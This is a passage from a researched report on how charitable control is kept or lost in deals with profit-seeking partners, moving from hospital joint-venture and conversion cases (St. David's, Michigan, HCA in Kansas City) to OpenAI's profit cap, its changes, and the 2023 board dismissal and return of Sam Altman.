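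The ruling's two examples were far apart, and it did not settle how to treat a hospital between them, such as one with an evenly split board and a strong charitable purpose. This uncertainty deterred some partners. California Healthline's *Hospital Joint Ventures* reported that nobody had yet found a whole-hospital venture that met the ruling's terms, and that several had collapsed, including Arlington's. Berger's *Rev. Rul. 98-15's impact* says the Arlington partners had agreed beforehand to dissolve the venture if they could not get the agency's approval, and they did so.

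Linda Miller, who ran an association of nonprofit hospital trustees, was delighted. She argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Rules on Hospital Partnerships* that the chains had been getting an owner's control for about half of what a takeover would have cost. Miller was campaigning against these deals, and hospitals replied that they sometimes needed a partner to stay competitive. But observers doubted that most chains would want a venture without at least equal control. If they were right, control was a large part of what the chains had been paying for, and a charity that received only the value of its buildings and equipment was underpaid.

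### St. David's and the reports nobody wrote

A dispute over St. David's Health Care System, which had long run a charitable hospital in Austin, Texas, soon tested the ruling. In 1996, short of money, St. David's put all its medical facilities into a partnership with HCA, then called Columbia/HCA, which added its own hospitals in the Austin suburbs. St. David's received 45.9% of the partnership and HCA 54.1%, according to Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture*. The IRS audited St. David's in 1998, decided that it had given up control, and revoked its exemption. St. David's paid the tax under protest and sued to get it back.

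A trial judge ruled for St. David's without holding a trial. The government appealed, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went through the partnership's documents almost clause by clause in *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003).

On paper, St. David's had a lot of power. The partnership agreement required the manager to run the hospitals for the community's benefit, which included treating emergency patients whether or not they could pay. St. David's appointed half of the board, and the board could pass nothing without a majority of those appointees. St. David's chose the first chief executive with HCA's approval and could dismiss the chief executive without it. It could cancel the manager's contract if the manager endangered St. David's tax exemption. In some circumstances it could ask to dissolve the partnership.

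The court found a weakness in nearly all of these powers. The board voted only on major matters such as budgets, large debts and the sale of the business. An HCA subsidiary called Galen ran the hospitals day to day, and its contract lasted until 2050 as long as an HCA company remained a general partner. Galen's fee included 1% of the partnership's net revenue, which gave it some reason to put income first. St. David's could sue if Galen neglected the community, but the judges doubted that it would go to court over every decision. They were also unsure whether St. David's would really cancel the contract without HCA's consent, or could get a more charitable manager if it did.

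The right to dissolve the partnership was weaker still. St. David's could use it only if a later change in the law threatened its tax exemption, and only on the advice of a lawyer acceptable to both partners. If the partnership dissolved, neither partner could compete in the Austin area for two years. HCA could have withstood that because it had hospitals all over the country, but St. David's operated only in the Austin area, so HCA had little reason to take a threat to dissolve seriously.

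St. David's argued that the court should look at what the hospitals did rather than who controlled the partnership, and pointed to its free emergency care and the research grants it funded from its profits. The court had "no doubt" that the partnership provided important medical services, and said it would have been inclined to rule for St. David's if those services had been the test. But a charity must operate primarily for charitable purposes, and a hospital can treat many poor patients while a substantial part of its work serves a partner's profits. The court would presume that the partnership was serving the for-profit partner's interests if that partner had formal or effective control.

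This disagreement matters for any mission-locked company. A test of results is about whether the public is benefiting now, while a test of control is about who will make the decisions once that benefit becomes expensive. The court preferred the test of control because a charity without control cannot ensure that good results continue. But control may be hard to observe until the partners disagree.

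The one piece of evidence about how the arrangement worked in practice concerned the chief executive's annual report to the board on how much charity care the hospitals had provided. The partnership agreement required this report, but it seems that nobody prepared one for 1996 and that none existed at all until the IRS began its audit. St. David's could dismiss the chief executive, but it did not claim to have imposed any penalty. The court thought that if St. David's could not enforce a clause specifically about charity care, its other powers were in serious doubt.

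The appeals court therefore refused to decide the case on the documents alone. A judge may rule without a trial only if the two sides have no real dispute about facts that matter. Here the documents supported both sides, and the outcome depended on whether St. David's could and would use its powers. The court cancelled the earlier ruling and sent the case back.

In March 2004 a jury found for St. David's. The jury gave no explanation, so it is not known which of the hospital's powers persuaded it. The government filed a notice of appeal but dropped the appeal, according to Health Law Blog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). St. David's chief executive said a defeat could have cost the hospital nearly $40 million in tax, interest and penalties.

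The verdict makes it harder to treat St. David's as a charity that had lost control of its hospital. The missing reports were still a failure of oversight, but complexity did little to cause it. The duty to report was plain, and half of the people entitled to the report were St. David's own appointees, who could have asked for it at any meeting. Only an outside auditor with the power to remove the tax exemption got the reports written.

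### A Michigan ruling and the first state conversion laws

State attorneys general worried instead that they often heard about these ventures late or learned too little about them. In 1996 Columbia/HCA planned to buy half of Michigan Capital Healthcare, a nonprofit hospital system in Lansing, and to put in $20 million for debts, equipment and buildings. Michigan's attorney general, Frank Kelley, sued in June. Some of the ten counts in his complaint alleged breaches of the rules on notifying the attorney general and disclosing information, according to Relias Media's *Michigan wins battle to block Columbia/HCA from joint venture with non-profit hospital*.

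Judge James Giddings blocked the deal that September in Kelley v. Michigan Affiliated Healthcare System. His ruling went further than the IRS later did, because he thought it wrong to commit charitable assets to a profit-making joint venture at all, however the partners divided control. An outright sale would have been legal if it complied with the hospital system's charter and state law. Michigan Capital said it would appeal unless the judge reconsidered. Columbia/HCA's spokesman, Jeffrey Prescott, said the company's money allowed hospitals to do more for their communities, and challenged critics to name a community that was worse off.

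The ruling makes sense even though a sale gives the chain the whole hospital and a joint venture gives it half. A sale produces money that a court or an attorney general can count and direct to a charity. In a joint venture, the charity's property stays mixed with the chain's, so somebody has to keep checking whom it serves.

None of the six states in GAO's study had a law specific to hospital conversions when its deals took place. Attorneys general had to rely on general charity law, which in Louisiana gave the attorney general no authority over these deals. Nebraska and California passed such laws in 1996. By August 1997, 24 states and the District of Columbia had laws affecting conversions.

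Nebraska's legislators had a local example in Columbia's negotiations for Clarkson, an Omaha hospital, which had ended up in court. Clarkson was reported to be withdrawing from the deal the day before the floor debate on the bill in March 1996. In that debate, one senator described the bill as "primarily a disclosure statute" (Nebraska Legislature, 1996). The legislators feared a case like one the senator had heard about second-hand, in which a Tennessee hospital board sold its hospital without knowing the price and then spent two years in court trying to find out.

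Nebraska law requires anyone acquiring a nonprofit hospital to apply to the state's health department and notify the attorney general. According to Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Acquisition of hospital; approval required; exception; notice; application; procedure* (2023), the application must include the price, the terms, a copy of the agreement and an independent expert's analysis of the effects. All of it is a public record. During the debate, the sponsors dropped a requirement that the attorney general review every sale and let that office decide whether to do so, but they kept disclosure mandatory. Nebraska citizens can therefore read the kind of contract that GAO's investigators mostly failed to get.

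California's law, which took effect in January 1997, relies more on the attorney general. A nonprofit needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells a material part of its hospital assets to a for-profit company, and the attorney general must hold at least one public hearing first. Anyone can read the nonprofit's notice and the rest of the public file. Directors who negotiate a conversion may not take payment from the buyer.

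California's law also covers transfers of control. The current text, published by FindLaw, requires a nonprofit to get consent before handing over the governance of a material part of its operations, even if it sells nothing. Any arrangement, written or unwritten, that shifts voting control of its board counts as a transfer. Blue Cross of California had argued that it owed nothing because the nonprofit still existed. A hospital would find that argument much harder to make under this wording.

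Two outside reviewers of GAO's draft objected to this much openness. They warned that publicity could lower a hospital's price or expose trade secrets, and one preferred a review by the attorney general with an independent valuation. That might work where the office has the staff and the will. But publicity has also raised prices, as it did when rival bidders found out how little Health Net's managers were offering. And when a review is confidential, as it was in Virginia, the public cannot tell whether the attorney general did it carefully.

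The new laws were most effective before a sale closed, and less effective at holding a buyer to its promises about the following five or ten years. Nebraska could revoke the licence of a hospital that broke its commitments, but a state would hesitate to close a community's hospital over its owner's underspending.

### Kansas City and the promise to spend $450 million

Health Midwest, a nonprofit with nine hospitals around Kansas City, agreed in November 2002 to sell them to HCA for $1.125 billion. The Missouri Court of Appeals describes the contract in *Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, Missouri v. HM Acquisition, LLC* (2017). HCA promised to spend or commit to spend $300 million on capital projects, such as buildings and equipment, within two years of closing, and $50 million in each of the next three years, for a total of $450 million. It also promised more than $500 million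 in charity care, according to Health Forward Foundation's *Judge John Torrence Rules in Favor of Health Forward in Lawsuit* (2013).

The contract had some strong terms. HCA had to report every year on how it had kept its promises, with "a specific accounting" of its capital spending. If it spent too little in any period, it had to pay the shortfall to Health Midwest immediately.

Four days after signing, Health Midwest sued the attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas to stop them from deciding how the sale proceeds would be used. It settled with Missouri in 2003 by agreeing to create a new charity that would receive 80% of the proceeds, the Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City (now the Health Forward Foundation). Missouri's attorney general kept the right to monitor HCA and enforce its promises. A third agreement, in 2004, made the foundation a party to the sale contract, and HCA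 later based an argument on the wording of that agreement.

Health Midwest, which received the annual reports, had sold its hospitals and expected to dissolve five or six years after the sale. The foundation, which would benefit if HCA had underspent, sued in October 2009, after all the spending deadlines had passed.

HCA's first defence was that the foundation had no standing to sue. Under the 2004 agreement, the foundation took on Health Midwest's obligations but expressly did not receive its rights. Another paragraph allowed any party to sue to make the others perform. The appeals court called the two provisions "incongruent" and decided that the foundation could sue. If HCA had won this point, the foundation could not have enforced the spending promises, and the task would have fallen to the attorney general or to a nonprofit that was preparing to close.

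The second dispute was over what counted as capital spending. HCA had built two new hospitals, in Lee's Summit and Independence, and counted the cost towards the $450 million. The foundation said the money was meant for the hospitals HCA had bought. The third was over what "commit" meant. HCA's reports listed lump sums it intended to spend on new hospitals at an unspecified time, and HCA claimed these as commitments.

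In January 2013, after more than two weeks of hearings, Judge John Torrence decided for the foundation on both questions and awarded it at least $161.9 million. He could not calculate the full amount from HCA's reports, so he ordered an accounting supervised by a court-appointed expert. On charity care, he wrote that HCA had produced no documents or witnesses showing it had provided the promised amount, according to Insurance Journal's *Missouri Judge Says Hospital Corp. Owes Foundation $162M* (2013). The promise came to about $65 million a year. Torrence appointed an auditor for the charity care question as well.

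During the accounting, HCA agreed that it had fallen short by another $77.5 million under the judge's reading of the contract. In December 2015 the court ordered it to pay $433.7 million, made up of $239.4 million for the shortfall, $167.1 million in interest and $27.2 million in legal fees and related costs.

The appeals court more than halved this in January 2017. It held that the new hospitals did count, because the contract defined capital spending by HCA's accounting policies, and under ordinary accounting rules the cost of a new building is a capital expense. But HCA had still missed its deadlines, because reporting that it planned to spend money was not a commitment under those rules. Extra spending in one period could count towards later periods, but not towards earlier ones. For example, a buyer that spent $200 million in the first two years and $250 million over the next three would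 reach $450 million but still owe $100 million for the first period.

The court also removed all interest accrued before the judgment. Such interest is due only if the debtor could readily have worked out what it owed, and here that had taken an expert and years of litigation. HCA benefited from this uncertainty even though it had the spending records and had written the vague reports. The rule makes sense when both sides have equally little information, but it weakens the incentive to report clearly when one side keeps the accounts.

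The reduced judgment was $188.1 million. HCA settled for $160 million two weeks later, according to KCUR's *Kansas City Health Care Foundation, HCA Settle Litigation For $160 Million* (2017). KCUR is a public radio station whose health reporting the foundation helps fund. HCA had already paid $15 million to settle the claim about charity care. The company said it was pleased with the ruling on the new hospitals, disagreed with the rest, and had invested more than $1 billion in the area over 14 years.

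HCA had a fair case on the substance. Nobody disputed on appeal that it had spent more than $450 million within five years, counting the new hospitals, and Torrence himself had found that it made every necessary improvement to the old ones. Kansas City mainly lost time, because the money arrived later than HCA had promised. But early investment was part of the price HCA had agreed to, and Health Midwest had sold its hospitals because it could not pay for improvements itself.

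The foundation had no account of the spending that it could check. Although it had a contract, a guarantee from HCA and annual reports, it needed more than seven years of litigation to find out what it was owed and collect it. A simpler set of agreements would have spared it the argument about standing but left the reports just as unclear. To make them clearer, the contract needed to define a commitment, state whether new hospitals counted, and give someone independent a right to inspect the accounts every year. The attorney general's right to monitor HCA was broad enough in principle, but it was the foundation that brought the case. OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general will likewise depend on whether somebody checks them after the deal closes.

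HCA's 2019 purchase of Mission Health in Asheville, North Carolina, included an independent monitor. The state's attorney general still sued HCA in 2023, alleging that it had failed to maintain the emergency and cancer care it had promised. HCA denied breaking the agreement and argued that the agreement contained no promise about the quality of care. On that reading, a monitor could confirm that an emergency room was open but would have no standard for judging its wait times.

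## OpenAI's profit cap and how its terms changed, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 OpenAI promised the public that its investors would receive only a limited profit and that its nonprofit would get the rest. It kept most of the contracts behind this promise private, whereas the foundation in Kansas City had a copy of HCA's promise. In 2023 The Economist reported that the limit would start to rise, and in 2025 OpenAI removed it.

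### Why OpenAI wanted a cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its founders expected donations to pay for the research. They pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says that only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023). Meanwhile, computing costs were climbing fast. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, says that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018.

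In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company that could raise money from investors and offer staff something like startup shares. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined by OpenAI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe to investors and staff, and the nonprofit would own the rest. Sam Altman, the chief executive, once said that OpenAI might capture "all future value in the universe" and that it was not okay for one group of investors to have it.

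OpenAI said that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance. It had already considered at least one, the public benefit corporation (PBC). The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists a September 2017 certificate for an OpenAI PBC among the exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which took that form in 2025. A PBC could have raised money, but the form does not limit what investors receive.

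### The entities

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money and have little say. OpenAI used this form to separate control from profit:

- OpenAI, Inc. was the nonprofit. Three of its eight directors in March 2019 were employees of the partnership.
- OpenAI GP LLC belonged entirely to the nonprofit and managed the partnership on its behalf.
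- OpenAI LP was the capped-profit partnership. It employed most of the staff, about 100 people at the time.
- Investors and employees were the limited partners. They had a claim on profits up to their caps, but could not choose who ran the company.

Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. On a natural reading, this rule would also have barred them from voting to raise a cap.

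The structure grew more layers around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion commitment in January 2023. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) dates OpenAI Global, LLC, the company in which Microsoft held its interest, to December 28, 2022. Domdomegg, in *OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart on the image library Wikimedia Commons, traces the chain of ownership. From the top down, it runs:

1. Aestas Management Company, LLC, in which employees held units
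2. Aestas, LLC
3. OpenAI Holdings, LLC, whose members also included various individuals
4. OAI Corporation
5. OpenAI Global, LLC, the new capped-profit company
6. OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which was the new name of OpenAI LP
7. OpenAI, LLC, the parent of most of the foreign subsidiaries

Aestas Management Company used to be called OpenAI Holdings, LP, a different entity from OpenAI Holdings, LLC, which is two levels below it. According to Kahn's *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (2023), the nonprofit, the employees and the venture investors jointly owned the holding company above OpenAI Global, but the nonprofit controlled that holding company through another LLC. Microsoft and the other investors therefore had no vote on hiring or dismissing the chief executive.

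### What an investor could earn

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. These investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion, and only profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The well-known cap of 100 times applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each limited partner and expected later caps to be lower, since later investors would be taking less risk. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, outside the first round, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, Fortune (2019) reported. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. With a cap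 of nine times, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million. The post suggests describing OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with investors, rather than as a "capped-profit company".

The order of payments also mattered. OpenAI issued profit participation units, which are rights to a share of future profits, instead of ordinary stock. A 2023 agreement put Microsoft ahead of the other investors. Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI would have had to earn about $17.3 billion in profit to reach that point, leaving about $4.3 billion for everyone else. Investors could then keep collecting until they reached their caps, after which all further profit would go to the nonprofit.

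The nonprofit had a second claim, a capped stake of its own that it received in 2019 in exchange for transferring assets to the partnership. The stake was a fair price for those assets, according to an independent valuation. But neither claim had a payment date. The company had told investors that it might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash in research. It lost $540 million in 2022, and for years there was no profit to which the cap could apply.

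### A cap that rises by 20% a year

*Non-profit motives* mentioned in a parenthesis that, "thanks to a rule change", the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. This would normally mean that the increases compound, so that after *t* increases the cap is 100 × 1.2^*t* times the investment. It could also mean that the cap rises each year by 20% of its original level, which would add 20 to the multiple each time. After ten increases, the cap would be about 619 times the investment on the first reading and 300 times on the second.

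| Number of increases | Cap if they compound | Most that $10 million can return | Cap if they do not compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | $1 billion | 100 times |
| 5 | 249 times | $2.5 billion | 200 times |
| 10 | 619 times | $6.2 billion | 300 times |
| 25 | about 9,540 times | $95.4 billion | 600 times |

Investors had a reasonable argument for some increase in the cap, because a return of 100 times is worth less the longer it takes to arrive. It amounts to about 58% a year over ten years, but only about 17% over 30. A fixed cap also gives investors a reason to demand their money early, which OpenAI might not want while it is still spending heavily on research.

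But a compound increase of 20% a year does much more than protect investors from delay. Suppose an early stake is worth 50 times its cost when the increases begin. If it then gains 30% a year, it passes a fixed cap of 100 times in less than three years, but it does not reach the rising cap until the ninth year. If it gains 20% a year or less, it never reaches the rising cap, and the nonprofit never receives any excess from it, however large the company becomes. If the increases also applied to the lower caps given to later investors, a cap of nine times would exceed 100 times after 14 increases.

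Even so, the rising cap might have limited the earliest investors, because OpenAI's value was growing much faster than 20% a year. A planned share sale in November 2023 valued it at $86 billion, and in October 2025 it was worth about $500 billion. Without dilution from later fundraising, a stake bought when the company was worth less than $5 billion would by then have been worth more than 100 times its cost on paper. Dilution was probably substantial, so the true multiples were lower. The cap would have mattered much more if OpenAI had become enormously profitable within a few years than if the same profits had arrived slowly.

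Outsiders could find almost no sign of the change in official documents. The Information had also reported it, but *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* notes that OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged it. The 2019 announcement gave the original cap of 100 times an investment. It warned that OpenAI might "update our implementation as the world changes", but its readers could not have known that the terms had changed, who had approved this, or whether the increases applied to every investor. An attorney general could have demanded the answers, but only after noticing the press reports and seeing why they mattered to a charity.

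### Which documents the public could read

Some of the governing documents were easy to find. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, on file with Delaware, states its charitable purpose. The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, sets out principles for pursuing that purpose. In 2019, OpenAI also published parts of its investor paperwork, including a boxed warning, and quoted a provision that kept the nonprofit in control.

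The partnership agreement, and later the LLC operating agreement, set out the company's duty to put the mission ahead of profit and the nonprofit's powers as manager. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI staff, lawyers and others, tried to judge the planned restructuring against these powers. Neither the full agreement nor the investors' individual caps were public, so the campaign had to rely on the passages of the agreement that OpenAI had chosen to quote. In August 2025 the advocacy group Encode publicized an open letter in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, nine former OpenAI team members and many others asked the company about the caps and the operating agreement.

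Wired reported in 2024 that OpenAI's nonprofit had told the Internal Revenue Service in its tax filings that anyone could see its governing documents. When Wired asked for them, OpenAI refused and said that its policy had changed. The refusal probably did less to hide the profit caps than it might seem, because the caps were in the subsidiary's agreements with investors. OpenAI could have released the nonprofit's documents and still kept the caps private.

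OpenAI says it told California about the 2019 change. It cites an annual registration report dated November 30, 2020, about 20 months after the change was announced. The report notified the attorney general that a subsidiary existed, which is different from providing the agreements that determined how much of the subsidiary's profit would reach the charity.

Competition authorities had trouble as well. In December 2023, after UK officials said they were preparing to investigate the alliance with Microsoft, OpenAI changed its website's description of Microsoft from "minority owner" to having a "minority economic interest". OODA Loop's *How Microsoft’s multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*, which reproduces part of a news report, adds that the page still gave June as the date of its last update. OpenAI said it had only clarified the wording and its agreement with Microsoft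 had not changed. That may well be true, since Microsoft held a right to profits and no conventional shares, but readers could not confirm it without seeing the agreement.

Musk had better access to information than most people outside the company. Altman sent him the term sheet for the partnership in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. In May 2023, Musk's lawyer arranged to visit OpenAI's headquarters and review documents about its structure and Microsoft's rights. Yet at trial in 2026, Musk did not seem clear on what Microsoft's cap was when a lawyer asked him, according to The Verge's *We’re still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet*. Musk also said he had not reviewed the original proposal very closely, so he was unclear partly because he had not read what he had.

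### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would replace its "complex capped-profit structure" with one in which everyone held ordinary stock. Altman said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. The company told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because it could not offer traditional, easily understood equity. Those who did invest did so on condition that the structure would soon change. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI believed its new plan would satisfy a commitment to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank.

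Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* finds a problem in Altman's argument. If competition makes extreme profits unlikely, the caps will rarely reduce investors' returns, so investors should not care much about removing them. Their insistence on removing the caps suggests that they saw a real chance of reaching them. This is a good point, but unfamiliar terms can also put off investors who never expect to be affected by them. A fund manager has to explain a profit participation unit to others and may have trouble comparing it with a share in another company.

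Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain" OpenAI's ability to raise money. This is persuasive for the first round, but less so for an investor in 2025, whose cap was not public and might have been far lower. Obsolete also considered an extreme case, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI becomes worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would then receive less than 1% under the caps, and most of the value would go to the nonprofit. If the caps grew by 20% a year, however, the nonprofit's share would also depend heavily on how soon the profits came. The public therefore could not calculate the size of the right it was debating whether to give up.

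OpenAI could also have simplified its structure without removing the cap. A corporation can create a class of shares with a maximum payout and write that maximum into its charter. This would have given investors recognizable stock and kept the nonprofit's claim to returns above the cap, but investors' returns would still have been limited. OpenAI ended the caps in October 2025, and the nonprofit received ordinary equity and a right to more if the company grew enough.

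### Complexity or private documents

The chain of entities was hard to follow, and journalists complained about it. Fortune listed the layers and asked whether its readers were confused yet. But a volunteer patiently rebuilt most of the chain from public material for the chart on Wikimedia Commons. The chart's sources include a disclosure statement from Musk's lawsuit, securities filings, an email to former employees and OpenAI's instructions to suppliers about where to send invoices. Some of this material became available only because of the lawsuit, and a few of the chart's links are guesses.

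Even a complete chart of OpenAI's entities would not have shown what Microsoft could earn, whether the 20% increases compounded, or how much profit OpenAI had to make before the nonprofit received its excess. These terms would have been just as hidden if OpenAI had been a single LLC with a private operating agreement. Most of the opacity about the cap therefore came from private documents. Complexity made it somewhat worse because each investor had a separate cap. People kept quoting the 100x figure, although no single number could describe all the caps.

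A simpler structure would have helped only if it had moved the profit cap into a document the public could read, such as a corporate charter, which Delaware requires corporations to file with the state. Obsolete published the charter of OpenAI's new public benefit corporation on the day in October 2025 when the attorneys general conditionally approved the restructuring. If the cap had been in such a charter from the start, OpenAI would have had to file an amendment to make it rise by 20% a year.

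## What OpenAI's nonprofit board was told, 2019 to 2023

Several companies lay between OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, but the nonprofit's directors kept full legal control. They could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking any investor, and did so on November 17, 2023. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

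In November 2023 three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three depended heavily on what these colleagues told them. One of those three, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, later spoke publicly about what the board did not know.

### What Toner says the board missed

In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had for years made it hard for the board to do its job. She accused him of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She gave several examples but said she could not share them all.

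According to Toner, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance, and the directors learned about it on Twitter. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, did not dispute this in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter, and cited a law firm's review of the dismissal. That same week, Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT had been released as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This may explain why managers saw no need to consult the board. But the directors had no chance to ask questions before the release, and within two months of it Microsoft had agreed to invest another $10 billion.

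Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he kept describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. The forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* reproduces her words. The fund invests outside partners' money in young AI companies, and despite its name, Altman legally owned it until 2024. OpenAI said that this was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. The other directors needed to know about his ownership even if he stood to gain nothing. OpenAI kept directors with a stake in the business from voting on some conflicts of interest, and the board could not decide whether the fund raised a similar conflict without knowing who owned it. A one-page declaration of each director's outside interests would have given the board that information.

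Toner's claim about safety is harder to check. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. If so, the directors could not have judged whether those processes worked, because they misunderstood what the processes were. Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. She had lost her seat in the dispute and had reason to defend Altman's dismissal. Still, when OpenAI replied to her claims about ChatGPT and the fund, it gave explanations and did not deny them.

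### The dismissal and the return

On November 17 the board removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as a director. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Brockman then resigned from the company in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and tried to rehire Altman.

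Employees threatened to quit en masse and join Microsoft, which assured them it had jobs for all of them. On November 21 the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, said he regretted it and also left the board. Altman did not immediately regain his seat. Taylor and Summers joined Adam D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay, on the board.

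On December 8, 2023, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review these events. Taylor and Summers selected the firm and oversaw its work, according to OpenAI (2023). They had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to prefer a finding that supported that agreement. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary but kept the report private (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

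According to OpenAI's summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved fast, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it might destabilise the company.

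WilmerHale also concluded that the November 17 statement accurately described the board's reasons. One of those reasons was that Altman had not been candid, but the summary does not settle whether that was true. Taylor answered Toner by citing the finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. That finding is compatible with Toner's account, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misinforms them about safety checks even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous.

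The new board took the findings as grounds for full confidence in Altman, gave him back his seat and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could bring directors information that managers had not passed on. Outsiders had to rely on the summary. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is really hard to know how well such a company is governed, because it does not have to publish very much.

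### Why the dismissal did not last

Investors could not vote the board out, but the people resisting the dismissal did not need a vote because they could take away what the company relied on to operate.

Employees held rights to future profits and were about to sell some of them. The investment firm Thrive Capital completed a purchase from employees in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. While Altman was out, outside investors were withdrawing from such purchases and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. Employees therefore stood to lose a lot of money if he didn't return. They risked little by threatening to leave, because they had Microsoft's offer and skilled AI developers were scarce.

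Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's chief executive, but it supplied the computers OpenAI ran on. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Microsoft's share price fell after the news of Altman's dismissal, and Microsoft took a central part in negotiating his return.

These details come from *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review on how profit pressure weakens companies' commitment to a social mission. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used the term "amoral drift" for a problem in public companies. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a clean company because it could earn more by polluting. Each shareholder may dislike pollution, but one small holding hardly affects the result, so most sell. The directors expect this, so they adopt the polluting strategy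 themselves to avoid a takeover. Hart and Zingales suggested remedies that move power from shareholders to the board or a controlling owner, much as OpenAI did when it gave control to a nonprofit.

The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from the wrong people. Ordinary shareholders want profit but can do little damage by leaving. Employees paid only a salary can do damage by leaving, but they usually prefer a stable employer to a risky one. Employees and suppliers paid in equity, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", share the shareholders' appetite for risk and can cripple the company. Startups pay them in equity because they seldom have enough cash for scarce skills and computing, both of which AI companies need in unusually large amounts.

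One possible remedy is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted from the mission could easily manipulate the measure, so the chapter favours an outside assessor. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. Alternatively, the company could pay employees in cash instead of equity, raising the money through bonds it need not repay if it keeps to its mission. It would be difficult to find enough investors to buy those bonds.

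The chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI's board as speculation. Its evidence shows that employees had a financial motive, but not that they acted on it. They may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry about a sudden decision that nobody had explained to them.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School question whether such a board ought to win. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, according to an abstract on LexBlog, they object that OpenAI and Anthropic take money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up for the mission. They find only one earlier example, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. This is a serious objection to the idea of mission drift. OpenAI's directors acted without a full inquiry and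 nearly emptied the company of staff. If the dismissal was a mistake, the employees and Microsoft corrected it, and their success is not evidence that profit weakened the mission.

The employees and Microsoft could have resisted even a careful and justified dismissal in the same ways. Evidence of serious misconduct might have won over some employees, but the board could not have counted on that. So whether or not the directors were right, they lost mainly because they lacked practical power. Any board with the same legal powers, equity-holding staff and dependence on a single supplier would have been in a similar position.

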